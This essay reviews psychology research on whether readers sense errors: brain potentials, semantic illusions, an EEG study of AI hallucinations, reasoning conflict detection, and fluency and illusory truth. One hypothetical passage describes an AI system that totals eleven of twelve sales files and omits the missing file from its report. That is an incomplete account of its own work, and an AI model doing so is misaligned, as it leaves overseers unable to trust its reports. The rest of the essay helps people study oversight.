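To test whether a reader's brain reacts to a wrong word, researchers usually look for two changes in scalp voltage. One is the N400, a negative shift that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. *Co‐Registered Eye‐Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context* (Copeland and Payne, 2025) describes it as a measure of how easily the reader gets at a word's meaning. Every meaningful word evokes an N400, and it is larger when the context has prepared the reader less for that word. After "She shut the front window and locked the back", the word "door" evokes a small N400, "room" a larger one, and "note" the largest.

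The P600 is a positive shift, strongest towards the back of the head, about 600 milliseconds after the word. Researchers first linked it to grammar, but words that make no sense can evoke it too. Many now think it occurs when the reader notices a conflict and goes back over the sentence, though they disagree about the details. It also depends on the reader's task. Copeland and Payne cite an experiment in which implausible words evoked this late response when people had to judge each sentence's plausibility, but not when they simply read.

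A false statement can evoke a larger N400 if the reader strongly expects the true one, as with a sentence about red school buses. But the N400 grows with a word's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word is given the words before it, and a false word that suits its context may not be surprising. Language models tend to choose words that are probable in context, so many of their false words should produce little N400 response. This is an inference from how the models work, but it agrees with the results when researchers swapped in false words that fit the theme.

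### Whether missed anomalies leave a trace

The psychologists Jason Bohan and Anthony Sanford studied anomalies that readers notice about half the time, which let researchers compare cases where people catch a false word with cases where they miss the same word. In one short story from Bohan's *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (2007), gunmen force a jumbo jet to land in Canada, and the authorities negotiate with "the scared and desperate hostages" when they should be negotiating with the hijackers. In the control version, the authorities communicate with the hostages, which makes sense.

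Bohan tracked people's eyes as they read stories. He told them that some stories might contain a word that didn't belong, and asked them to knock on the table if they found one. They reported 49.7% of the anomalies. In a quiz afterwards, everyone answered every question about the underlying facts correctly.

In *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, Bohan and Sanford (2008) concluded that anomalies disrupted reading only when people consciously reported them. When people noticed an anomaly, they looked at that part of the text for an average of 718 milliseconds, compared with 558 for the control version, and they looked back more often from the words that followed. When they missed it, their reading showed no consistent sign of disruption. They seemed to have been reading less carefully already, since their first glance at the words just before the anomaly lasted 237 milliseconds,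 compared with 265 in the control stories.

A later eye-movement study by Cook, Walsh and colleagues (2016), *Validation of semantic illusions independent of anomaly detection*, conflicts with Bohan's result. Participants read statements and judged them true or false. Anomalies caused some difficulty later in reading, whether or not people detected them. Having to judge every statement may have made people check the content more closely than Bohan's readers, who were mainly reading to answer comprehension questions. If so, the result is encouraging for reviewers, who also read to judge. However, slower reading is not a feeling of error, and the readers who missed the anomalies still accepted the false statements.

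Bohan also recorded brain responses while people read similar stories one word at a time. Blatant anomalies, such as cleaning a floor with mud, evoked a larger N400. Subtle ones did not, even when people caught them. The 73% of subtle anomalies that people caught evoked a late positive response like the P600, and the ones they missed evoked neither response.

The missed anomalies seemed to evoke a slight negative shift between 300 and 500 milliseconds, which could have been a faint sign of unconscious detection. Bohan was doubtful because the shift appeared further forward on the head than an N400 normally does, and because people had missed so few anomalies that it could have been due to chance. It might also have reflected low confidence. When his laboratory repeated the experiment with spoken stories, people missed slightly more anomalies, which gave more data, and the shift disappeared.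 The group's published study, *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* (Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues, 2011), reported no evidence of unconscious detection.

People who fell for the illusion did, however, feel some doubt. Beucler and colleagues asked people how sure they were of each quick first answer. In the first experiment, people who missed a swap were 72.1% sure on average, compared with 90.3% for people who answered an undistorted question correctly. In the second, the averages were 70.7% and 87%.

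Part of that gap probably comes from people who didn't know the answer. In the first experiment, about 14% of the wrong first answers to distorted questions were "don't know" or an option that was wrong in any version of the question. If the people who gave these answers were only about 40% sure, as people were when they got an undistorted question wrong, and everyone else was as sure as usual, average confidence would be about 83%. The actual figure was 11 points lower, so not knowing the answer doesn't explain all of the doubt.

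Much of the doubt came from people who caught the swap when they saw the question again. Those who missed it both times had lost much less confidence, and in the first experiment their loss was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers excluded "don't know" answers. Doubt was therefore weakest for the errors people missed again on a second look, which are the ones where a reviewer most needs a warning.

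### Brain responses to AI hallucinations

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, tested people on errors that an AI system had made by itself. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that can interpret pictures, to describe photographs, and picked 60 for which it had made something up. From each description they took one sentence with a clear error and one without. The errors included objects that weren't there, wrong numbers or actions, and wrong relations between things.

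Each of the 27 participants, most of them students, looked at a photograph for six seconds. One second after it disappeared, a sentence appeared one word at a time, with each word shown for three quarters of a second. Participants then said whether the sentence matched the photograph. The researchers recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG) throughout, using electrodes on the scalp.

On average, participants judged 101 of the 120 sentences correctly, or 84.29%. They caught between 86% and 91% of the errors, depending on the type, or about 88% when the types are weighted by how often they occurred. An overall score of 84% therefore implies that they also rejected about 20% of the accurate sentences. These rates give a d′ of about 2, which is higher than that of the reviewer in the earlier worked example, but the task was much easier than checking a four-paragraph answer.

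When people caught an error, their brain responses to the false words differed from their responses to true words in all four periods the researchers examined, from 50 to 750 milliseconds after the word appeared. The differences included a larger N400 and P600. When people missed an error, the researchers found no reliable difference in any period or in any of seven regions of the head.

They also trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples, to recognise hallucinated words from the EEG. They scored each classifier by how often it would rank a random false word above a random true one, so 0.5 means guessing. For errors that people caught, the best classifier scored 0.94 when trained on the same person's recordings and 0.86 when trained on other people's. For errors they missed, scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.53 for single words and from 0.49 to 0.57 for whole sentences. An EEG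 headset would thus mostly flag errors that the reviewer could have flagged without it.

Several features of the experiment weaken what looks like strong evidence that people's brains don't respond to the AI errors they miss. The most important is that people missed so few. They caught 88% of the errors, which left about seven missed errors per person, far fewer trials than researchers normally average. By the experimenters' own estimate, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

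The shortage of missed errors probably affected the classifiers even more. They could tell caught errors from true words, but they couldn't tell missed errors from either group, and scored between 0.46 and 0.55 when separating missed errors from caught ones. If the only problem had been that missed errors resembled true words, the classifiers should still have been able to separate them from caught errors. Several classifiers labelled almost everything as true when sorting missed errors from true words, and almost everything as caught when sorting missed errors from caught ones. Classifiers often do this when one group is too small to learn from, so their failure on missed errors is weak evidence about the brain.

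Zhu and colleagues also raise the possibility that people registered some errors subconsciously. In the N400 period, they found no reliable difference between missed and caught errors, which might mean that a missed error still evokes some sense of conflict. However, they also found no reliable difference between missed errors and true words, so the result is ambiguous. The detailed figures are some evidence against subconscious detection. After correction for the number of tests, missed and caught errors came close to differing reliably in five of the seven regions, with p-values of 0.057, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Missed errors and true words showed no hint of a difference, with p-values between 0.67 and 0.90.

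The large response to caught errors may not be a gut error signal. The task was to find errors, and people's brains respond more strongly to whatever they are looking for, so some of the response could come from recognising a target and preparing to answer "no". The difference between caught and missed errors also began within 120 milliseconds at the back of the head, which is very early for a reaction to a word's meaning. People may already have been paying less attention when the words they missed came up. There are hints of this in Bohan's eye-tracking data too.

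### Whether a missing reference explains the difference from the pupil findings

In the Tübingen experiments on switched photographs, people's pupils widened even when they didn't report the switch. Zhu and colleagues found no comparable response to missed hallucinations. This may be because people need something to compare an error with before their brain or pupils can react to it. The people in Tübingen had chosen a photograph moments earlier and could compare it with the one in front of them. But someone who looks at a photograph of a beach without noticing that it has four umbrellas, and then reads that there are three, has nothing to compare the false number with.

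If false statements felt right only because readers had no knowledge to compare them with, errors that contradict what a reader knows should have some detectable effect even when the reader misses them. The evidence is mixed. The lower confidence in the Moses experiments and the delayed difficulty that Cook and colleagues found both fit this prediction. But Bohan's readers all knew the relevant facts, and they missed half the anomalies without any consistent sign of disruption.

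Readers may notice an error only if the relevant knowledge comes to mind while they read. Someone who knows about Noah but doesn't think of him while reading the question would be little better placed to notice the error than someone who has never heard of him. This would explain Bohan's result and why experts still make such mistakes. But it is hard to test, because researchers would need to know what came to a reader's mind without relying on whether the reader caught the error. Zhu and colleagues didn't test what participants remembered of each photograph, so their data don't show whether participants never took in a detail or took it in and didn't use it.

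A simpler explanation is that the two studies counted different things as misses. The Tübingen researchers hadn't asked participants to report switches, and many noticed them but said nothing. Zhu and colleagues asked for a verdict after every sentence, which gave participants a reason to report any error they noticed, so the errors they missed were mostly ones they really hadn't noticed. The few comparable trials with colour photographs in Tübingen also showed no clear widening of the pupils, so little disagreement remains between the studies.

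A reviewer may read past 1879 without feeling that anything is wrong, either because they never learned when the canal opened or because they knew but didn't think of it. Reviewers who know the date will answer "1869" if someone asks them directly, just as Bohan's readers passed their quiz. Those who never learned it will have to look it up.

### Errors of omission

All of these experiments measured reactions to a false word, but an AI answer can also mislead by leaving something out. An account of shipping through the Suez Canal since the Second World War might contain only true sentences but omit that the canal was closed from 1967 to 1975. A reader who knows about the closure might notice the omission, but no word in the text would prompt them to think of it.

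Omissions matter more as people give AI systems whole tasks and then read the systems' own reports of the work. Suppose a manager asks an AI system to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files, and the system can find only eleven. Its report gives the correct total for those eleven and accurately describes how it added them up, but doesn't mention the missing file. The manager won't find a false statement in the report, however carefully they read it. They can find the problem by counting the files, but they have to think of doing so unprompted.

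## Checking reasoning: whether a flawed argument feels wrong

An argument can be flawed even when all its premises are true. Suppose an AI system writes that ships between Europe and Asia sail round Africa when the Suez Canal is closed, that many of them sailed round Africa in early 2024, and that the canal must therefore have been closed. The first two statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because ships can have other reasons to take the longer route. The canal was open, and shipping companies were avoiding attacks in the Red Sea.

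A reviewer could confirm the first two statements and accept the answer without noticing that the last step doesn't work. Psychologists test whether people sense flaws in reasoning by looking for signs, such as lower confidence or slower answers, that a person registers a clash between an intuitive answer and a rule of logic or probability. They call this conflict detection.

### A problem and its twin

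The usual method is to compare a problem that has a tempting wrong answer with a nearly identical one in which the tempting answer is right. *Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011) gives the example of Jo, who was picked at random from a group of 995 women and 5 men. Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and spends Friday nights out with friends, drinking beer and listening to loud music. The question is whether Jo is more likely to be a man or a woman.

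Most people say Jo is a man, because the description fits their idea of a young man. But before anyone reads the description, the odds are 199 to 1 that Jo is a woman. The description would reverse those odds only if it fit men more than 199 times as often as women. If it fit men 20 times as often, the odds that Jo is a man would be 20 to 199, a chance of about 9%.

In the twin problem, the group has 995 men and 5 women, and everything else stays the same. The description and the numbers both suggest a man. Someone who ignores the numbers should find the two problems equally easy and be equally sure of both answers. If people who wrongly answer "a man" to the first problem are slower or less sure than people who give that answer to the second, the numbers must have had some effect on them.

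### Signs of doubt behind wrong answers

De Neys and colleagues gave 247 students in Belgium six problems of this type, three with a conflict and three without. The students got 20% of the conflict problems right, compared with 95% of the others. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. They were about 10 points less confident on the conflict problems, and the gap was the same when the researchers counted only the wrong answers. The gap also appeared on the first problem each student saw, so the students hadn't simply learned during the test what to look for.

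A second experiment tested 147 students on a different mistake. After reading about a punctual, unimaginative man called Bill, most students thought he was more likely to be an accountant who plays in a rock band than to play in a rock band at all. That is impossible, because every accountant who plays in a rock band is also a person who plays in a rock band. The students got 24% of these problems right, and their confidence was again about 10 points lower than on the no-conflict versions.

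Younger people made the same mistakes with less doubt. Across both types of problem, confidence fell by 10 points among 16-year-olds but by only 4 among 13-year-olds. De Neys and colleagues say this is because the ability to monitor one's own thinking develops slowly.

The doubt rarely came with an explanation. De Neys and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people thought aloud as they solved similar problems. Those who gave the tempting answer hardly ever mentioned the size of the groups. They were like reviewers who feel doubt but can't diagnose the error.

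Response times show a similar pattern. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, gave 63 students in China problems with less lopsided groups, such as 700 nurses and 300 writers. When the description clashed with the numbers and students chose the answer that fit the description, they were less confident and took 5.0 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds when the two agreed. An earlier study found no slowing with groups of 70 and 30, so the effect may depend on how researchers present the problem.

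Some evidence suggests that the gut feeling of error is partly physical. De Neys and colleagues cite earlier work that measured palm sweating, which increases with arousal. Thirty students judged whether short arguments were logical, and both the best and worst reasoners sweated more when logic clashed with their beliefs. The extra sweating disappeared when other students saw the same arguments but only had to say whether they believed the conclusions. A reviewer who checks only whether an AI answer's conclusion sounds true may therefore not get this signal.

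In all these experiments, people worked out their own answers, whereas a reviewer judges somebody else's. *Recognizing biased reasoning* (Janssen, Velinga and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that difference matters. Its 159 participants solved classic reasoning problems and also read short descriptions of other people's decisions. Their confidence fell in both tasks when there was a conflict, though response times were a less reliable sign of conflict for the descriptions. This suggests that people can feel doubt about a reasoning error they didn't make themselves, which is encouraging for reviewers.

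### Believable conclusions and invalid arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the conclusion, so people can disbelieve the conclusion of a valid argument or believe the conclusion of an invalid one.

The argument "All mammals can walk, whales are mammals, so whales can walk" is valid, even though its conclusion is absurd. If all mammals could walk, whales could too, so the mistake is in the first premise. The argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are true, because many things that need water aren't flowers. Replacing "roses" with "humans" in the same argument would lead to the conclusion that humans are flowers.

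Invalid arguments with believable conclusions are the greater danger in a review, because a fluent AI answer usually reaches a conclusion that sounds reasonable, and the reviewer has to notice when the reasoning doesn't support it. The evidence for conflict detection is much weaker for these arguments. In one earlier pair of experiments, people took about 9 seconds to wrongly reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and about 6 seconds to correctly accept valid arguments with believable ones, which fits conflict detection. But they took about 7 seconds to wrongly accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and about 8 seconds to correctly reject invalid arguments with unbelievable ones, so they were, if anything, faster when they missed the error.

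In *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, Kosourikhina and Handley (2025) set out to explain this reversal. In their first experiment, 94 students in Australia judged 64 short arguments, assuming the premises were true, and rated their confidence in each judgment. The table gives an example of each kind of argument and the results for all arguments of that kind.

| Kind of argument | Example | Correct verdicts | Average confidence |
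|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | Black birds are ravens. This bird is black. So it's a raven. | 82% | 76 |
| Valid, unbelievable | Angry cats purr. This cat is angry. So it will purr. | 56% | 69 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | Animals that meow are dogs. This is a dog. So it meows. | 51% | 66 |
| Invalid, believable | Animals with beaks are birds. This is a bird. So it has a beak. | 28% | 72 |

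The students accepted 72% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and they were more confident in their verdicts on these than on the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. In a conflict problem, logic and believability point to different answers. The standard test of whether people detect the conflict compares their confidence in wrong answers to these problems with their confidence in right answers to no-conflict problems. The students were about 9 points less confident in the wrong answers when the arguments were valid, as expected, but about 10 points more confident when the arguments were invalid.

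People who rejected a believable conclusion were about 13 points less confident than people who accepted one, whether or not the argument was valid. A reviewer who correctly rejects a bad argument for a plausible claim may therefore feel less certain than a colleague who accepts it.

Kosourikhina and Handley explain the reversal by what people find intuitive. They gave students seven seconds to judge arguments containing nonsense words. One example was that if a reptile is a yesp then it's a saig, and this reptile is a saig, so it's a yesp. That argument is invalid, but students accepted 66% of such arguments, nearly as many as the 73% of valid ones they accepted. In a second experiment, 151 students accepted 62% of the invalid arguments and 63% of the valid ones. One likely reason is that people accept a conclusion if its words match those in the premises. In the argument about roses, the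 words match and the conclusion is believable, so the two intuitions agree and nothing prompts doubt. In the argument about meowing dogs, the words match but the conclusion is absurd, so people feel doubt even though logic and belief agree.

On this account, people detect a conflict when two rules of thumb give different answers, and a rule of logic may play no part. This explains why people often feel doubt when they make mistakes on the standard problems, where one of the two rules of thumb usually happens to give the logical answer.

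The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first, because it is debatable whether some of its "invalid" arguments are invalid. One printed example is "All whales are mammals. Mammals can walk. Whales can walk." If "mammals" means all mammals, this is a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and the older theory predicts lower confidence in it. The examples from the first experiment don't have this problem, and the reversal appeared in that experiment too.

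People seem to draw quick inferences without trying, but they draw bad ones as readily as good ones. Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, asked people to judge whether conclusions were valid on half the trials and believable on the other half. Kosourikhina and Handley cite this among several studies in which a conclusion's validity affected how believable people judged it to be, even though they had no reason to think about validity. Such results had seemed to show that people grasp logic intuitively, but *Logical intuition is not really about logic* reports three experiments in which arguments that only looked strong interfered with judgements of believability as much as valid ones did.

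### Counterexamples as a reference

People sometimes notice that an argument is invalid even when its conclusion is believable. *Implicit cues to logic?* (Bergeron, Gagnon-St-Pierre and Markovits, 2025) found that doubt depends on how easily a counterexample comes to mind. Its two studies had 100 people each and used only invalid arguments.

The first study used arguments such as "All animals have legs. Dogs have legs. So dogs are animals." It takes some effort to think of something that has legs but isn't an animal, such as a chair. People took 8.3 seconds on average to accept believable conclusions and 10.1 seconds to reject unbelievable ones, and they were more confident when they accepted. The second study used arguments such as "All dogs have legs. Labradors have legs. So Labradors are dogs." It's easy to think of something that has legs but isn't a dog, such as a cat. People who still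 accepted the believable conclusions took 10.8 seconds, compared with 7.8 seconds for those who rejected unbelievable ones, and they were less confident.

Readers can therefore check an argument against a counterexample, as they check a factual claim against a remembered date. Anyone who remembers the Red Sea attacks has a counterexample to the argument about ships sailing round Africa. Someone who knows equally well how to test an argument, but has never heard of the attacks, would have to invent one.

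In *Mechanisms of belief-logic conflict detection and early intuitive reasoning*, Kosourikhina (2025) found that several cues affected how sure people were about such arguments, but a conflict between belief and logic wasn't one of them. People also seldom changed their answers when given the chance. When they did, they were mostly correcting accidental errors on easy problems, so reconsidering seems to help more with those than with errors in reasoning.

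### Less confident can still mean very confident

A 10-point drop in confidence may be real but not much use to a reviewer. On the first problem in the experiment by De Neys and colleagues, students who gave the tempting wrong answer were about 0.6 standard deviations less confident than students who got a no-conflict problem, going by the published statistics. If both groups' ratings followed bell curves, d′ would be about 0.6. Someone who treated low confidence as a sign of error, and wrongly flagged 10% of the no-conflict problems, would then catch about 26% of the wrong answers.

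Even this probably overstates how well people sense errors. Conflict-detection studies mostly test whether people react differently to two types of problem, while a reviewer needs to tell right answers from wrong ones. The studies use easy problems that nearly everyone gets right as the comparison, but real work also includes hard problems that people solve correctly with little confidence.

Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, measured whether people feel less confident when their answers are wrong, which is the signal a reviewer needs. The test has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Most people first think it costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

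Mata gave these puzzles and a general-knowledge quiz to 59 students in Germany, then repeated the comparison with 90 students and a different quiz. In both studies, students were as confident in their wrong answers to the puzzles as in their correct answers to the quiz. They got about the same share of each test right, so the puzzles weren't harder for them. But in the first study, they thought they had solved an average of 2.4 of the three puzzles when they had solved 1.9, and they slightly underestimated their quiz score.

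The students had some awareness of their errors, since they were even more confident when they got a puzzle right. But the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller for the puzzles than for the quiz. An overseer therefore can't assume that a reviewer's confidence is equally reliable for every kind of check. A reviewer might be equally sure about a date and an argument, but be right only about the date.

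People can also be less confident in an answer without sensing an error. Suppose a person comes from a group of 700 nurses and 300 writers and is described as creative. If creative people are three times as common among writers as among nurses, the odds that the person is a writer are 900 to 700, or a chance of 56%. In the twin problem, with 700 writers and 300 nurses, the chance is about 88%. "Writer" is the better answer both times, but a perfect reasoner would be less sure of it in the first problem. Some of the doubt that Yang and colleagues found may therefore have been appropriate uncertainty about correct answers.

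The tempting answer is much harder to defend when the group has 995 women and 5 men. Even so, De Neys and colleagues accept that people may have weighed the numbers against the description and found the description more convincing. These people would know that the other answer had some merit, but they wouldn't feel that their own was wrong.

### Misreading the premises

Some people may feel no doubt because they have misread the problem. Someone who reads that the bat costs $1, instead of $1 more than the ball, gets 10 cents by correct arithmetic, so there is no conflict for them to notice.

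André Mata and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they solved reasoning problems and found that those who answered correctly were more likely to look at the premises that created the conflict. Frey, Bago and De Neys replied that people who answered wrongly hadn't necessarily missed the conflict altogether. Their reanalysis of one of the eye-tracking studies found that between 52% and 56% of the people who answered wrongly showed some sensitivity to it.

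Mata and Ferreira (2018) replied in *Response* that the share in their other study was only 33% to 44%. In earlier experiments, they had also asked people whether they could see any difference between a conflict problem and a slightly altered version without the conflict. When the researchers ruled out superficial cues such as text length, only 10.7% of those who had answered wrongly showed that they had noticed the difference.

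These figures don't all measure the same thing. A person can react to a clash without being able to identify the words that caused it, so the 10.7% may leave out people who felt some doubt. But if any difference in the expected direction counts as sensitivity, about half of people would pass by chance, and 52% to 56% would be only slightly higher.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Mata and Ferreira don't deny that people can detect conflict implicitly, and they cite a study by Frey, Johnson and De Neys in which only the people who knew the relevant rule showed signs of doing so. Both positions fit the idea that, to detect a conflict, a reader must take in the premise and have something in mind that clashes with it.

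This matters for AI output because an argument can depend on a very small word. If a summary says that most of the ships that avoided the canal were tankers, a quick reader may take it to mean that most tankers avoided the canal. If the next paragraph draws that conclusion, it will seem to repeat what they just read.

*Second-guess* (2019) used the bat-and-ball problem to examine how specific people's doubts are, since a vague sense that 10 cents is questionable is less useful than some idea of what is wrong with it. De Neys and colleagues claim only that people sense their answer isn't fully justified, without being able to identify the principle they have broken. A reviewer in that position can flag an argument for someone else to check, but may not be able to say which step to look at.

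### Harder problems and longer thought

The classic problems are short, and most depend on a single rule. *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026), from Utrecht University, tested whether the same people show signs of doubt as problems get harder. It used base-rate problems like the one about Jo, problems in which people confuse a probability with its reverse, and problems that require a full calculation with Bayes' rule.

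The share of people who showed conflict detection fell as the tasks became more complex. On the hardest task, whether it appeared at all depended on which errors the researchers analyzed. They also found little evidence that people who showed it on one task were more likely to show it on another, even though all three tasks drew on related knowledge of probability. So a reviewer with good hunches about simple statistical mistakes may not have them about complicated ones.

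In some experiments, people were slower and less confident when they gave wrong answers, even when the syllogisms were elaborate. But those tasks took only a few sentences to state, and people knew that each one was a test of logic.

Thinking for longer may not compensate when a flawed argument doesn't feel wrong. *Thinking in Vain* describes a base-rate experiment with 151 people that varied the strength of the stereotype separately from the size of the groups. For most participants, a single internal weighing of the evidence seemed to determine their choice, confidence and response time, and it gave far too much weight to the stereotype. If that is right, confidence isn't an independent check on an answer, because the same distorted weighing produces both.

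The model also predicts that people will spend too little time on the problems where thought would help most. In existing data from 2,428 people, thinking longer did little to help highly biased people correct their errors. Reviewers who are told to slow down may therefore take longer but still approve the same bad arguments.

### Long arguments from an AI system

None of these experiments had people check a long or AI-written argument. They provide only indirect evidence about such arguments, and most of it is discouraging.

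Doubt is a weaker sign of a flaw when an argument is longer. Suppose a reader feels doubt at 26% of flawed steps and 10% of sound ones, as in the calculation from the base-rate experiment, and that their reactions to the steps are independent. In a sound ten-step argument, they have a 65% chance of feeling doubt at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If one step is flawed, the chance is 71% (1 − 0.74 × 0.9⁹). Feeling doubt at some point would therefore hardly change the odds that the argument contains a flaw. If the reader ignored weak doubts, so that they questioned only 10% of sound arguments, they would catch about 13% of flawed ones.

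Real readers don't treat the steps separately, and a glaring error would stand out more than this. But in a long answer, statements that contradict each other may also be far apart. A reader may have to compare a conclusion in the ninth paragraph with a condition in the second, which they may remember only roughly by then.

Flawed reasoning is even harder to notice when its conclusion is plausible, because the reader has no reason to go back and look for the flaw. A reader who knew only that ships were going round Africa would find that the answer explained it, whereas one who knew that the canal had stayed open in 2024 would stop at the claim that it had closed and might then work out where the reasoning went wrong.

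## Why easy reading and a confident tone make errors feel right

Besides failing to sense errors, readers of well-written text can get a mild feeling that everything is in order. This feeling may outweigh a faint doubt or keep them from looking for reasons to doubt. Psychologists trace it to processing fluency, which is how easily a person reads something or thinks it through.

Many things affect that ease. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2020) lists the contrast between letters and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, and, for speech, clear audio and a familiar accent. Wording matters too. In an experiment described in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010), people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly",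 though both make the same claim. Reber and Unkelbach add that people seem unable to tell what has made a statement easy to read, so ease from any source can make it seem true.

Even the colour of the type can make a statement seem more true. Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level, whether or not the statements were true.

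There is also some evidence of a bodily response. *Is it all about the feeling?* describes an experiment that used electrodes to record people's facial muscle activity as they read sets of three words. When the words belonged together, the smiling muscle became more active and the frowning muscle relaxed. A reviewer's gut feeling that an answer is fine may therefore be a response to how well its words fit together.

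### Repeated statements

Repetition is the best-studied source of ease. In a 1977 experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, Hasher and colleagues had people rate forty statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as one that put the founding of the People's Republic of China in 1947, two years too early. In a later session, people rated another forty statements, half of them repeats, and judged the repeats more likely to be true than the new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

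Researchers long assumed that knowing a fact keeps people from believing a repeated falsehood, so that someone who knows the Pacific is the largest ocean won't come to believe it's the Atlantic just by reading that claim twice. Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) and found that repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew the facts. They concluded that people first go by how easy a statement is to process, and consult their knowledge only when it doesn't feel easy.

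It matters a great deal whether a reviewer relies first on memory or on ease of reading. Suppose a reviewer who tries to recall the Suez Canal's opening date succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose also that ease alone leads them to accept a date 20% of the time on first reading and 30% of the time once they have seen it before, and that they accept half of the dates that neither ease nor memory settles. If they consult memory first, repetition raises their chance of accepting the false date, 1879, only from 12% to 13%. If they rely on ease first, repetition raises that chance from 28% to 37%.

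*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes Fazio's conclusion. In a reanalysis of seven earlier datasets with improved versions of both models, neither came out clearly ahead. Two new experiments, with 324 people in total, both favoured the model in which memory comes first. Repetition had less effect on absurd falsehoods than on plausible ones, though it still had some. In the second experiment, people saw a hint before each statement. Before reading that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, for example, they might learn that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Relevant hints didn't shrink the effect of repetition, but they made people much better at telling true statements from false ones, so a reference at the right moment helps a lot.

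That pull is modest on average. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements, and warning people that some statements might be false did not reliably change it. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a cue meant to motivate people also did not weaken the effect.

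What people did when they first saw a statement mattered much more. The effect was 0.42 standard deviations when they had done something unrelated to its truth, such as rating how interesting it was, but only 0.10 when they had judged whether it was true. This suggests that reviewers benefit from checking each claim as they first read it. Skimming a draft for style in the morning and checking its facts in the afternoon gives the false date a chance to become familiar. But the protection from checking early may disappear after about two days, according to evidence cited by Ye and colleagues.

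### The feeling of rightness

Ease also affects how long people keep thinking. The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues study this by having people answer each problem twice. People first give the answer that comes to mind, often against a deadline or while doing a second task. They rate their feeling of rightness, meaning how strongly the answer felt correct when it came to mind. They then reconsider the problem and give a final answer.

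Ackerman and Thompson (2017) report in *Meta-Reasoning* that people whose first answer feels right spend little time rethinking it and seldom change it. When it feels less right, they think for longer and are more likely to change it. But answers that come to mind quickly tend to feel right whether or not they are correct, so the feeling is not a good guide to which answers need rethinking.

Anagram experiments are a little closer to reviewing because people judge a solution that someone else supplies. Researchers varied the delay between the anagram and the proposed solution, and people were more likely to accept solutions that appeared sooner. This suggests that ease can make someone else's answer feel right, but the delays were fractions of a second, so we can infer little about how fast a chatbot should reply.

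Errors sometimes feel wrong. After trying problems like the one about the bat and the ball, people who had answered wrongly reported a stronger feeling of error than those who had answered correctly. But the researchers didn't let participants revise their answers, so Ackerman and Thompson couldn't say whether the feeling would have made them think again.

People also require less confidence in an answer the longer they spend on a problem. Early on, they usually answer only if they are fairly sure. Some eventually gave answers they were only 20% sure of, even though they could have said "I don't know". If reviewers behave the same way, someone who has struggled with a difficult passage for twenty minutes may approve it despite doubts that would have led them to flag it at the start. Nobody seems to have tested this with reviewers.

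### When ease is a good sign of truth

Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on ease is often reasonable. People mostly say what they believe, and much of what they believe is true, so most of the statements that repetition has made easy should be true as well. They set out the argument with Bayes' theorem, which gives the chance that a statement is true if it is easy to process, or fluent:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

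Here P(fluent | true) is the share of true statements that are fluent, and P(fluent | false) is the share of false ones. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The two shares then cancel out, leaving

P(true | fluent) = P(true).

If 90% of the statements a person encounters are true, then 90% of the fluent ones are true. Reber and Unkelbach argue that this justifies believing fluent statements, because someone who does so will be right more than half the time. But under the same assumption, 90% of the statements that aren't fluent are true too. The argument supports trusting what one reads in general, but gives no reason to trust it more when it reads easily.

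In their example, 90 of 100 fluent statements are true, and people accept 60 of the 100. They would accept 54 of the true statements and reject 4 of the false ones, so they would judge 58 correctly. Someone who accepted 60 statements at random would do equally well on average, and someone who believed all 100 would get 90 right.

Ease of reading is evidence of truth only if true statements read easily more often than false ones. It multiplies the odds that a statement is true by P(easy | true) / P(easy | false), so the odds don't change when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and 80% of the right answers read easily but only 40% of the wrong ones do. Then about 95% of the easy answers are right, compared with 75% of the others. If 80% of the wrong answers read easily too, both figures are 90%, and a reviewer learns nothing about whether an answer is right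 from how easily it reads.

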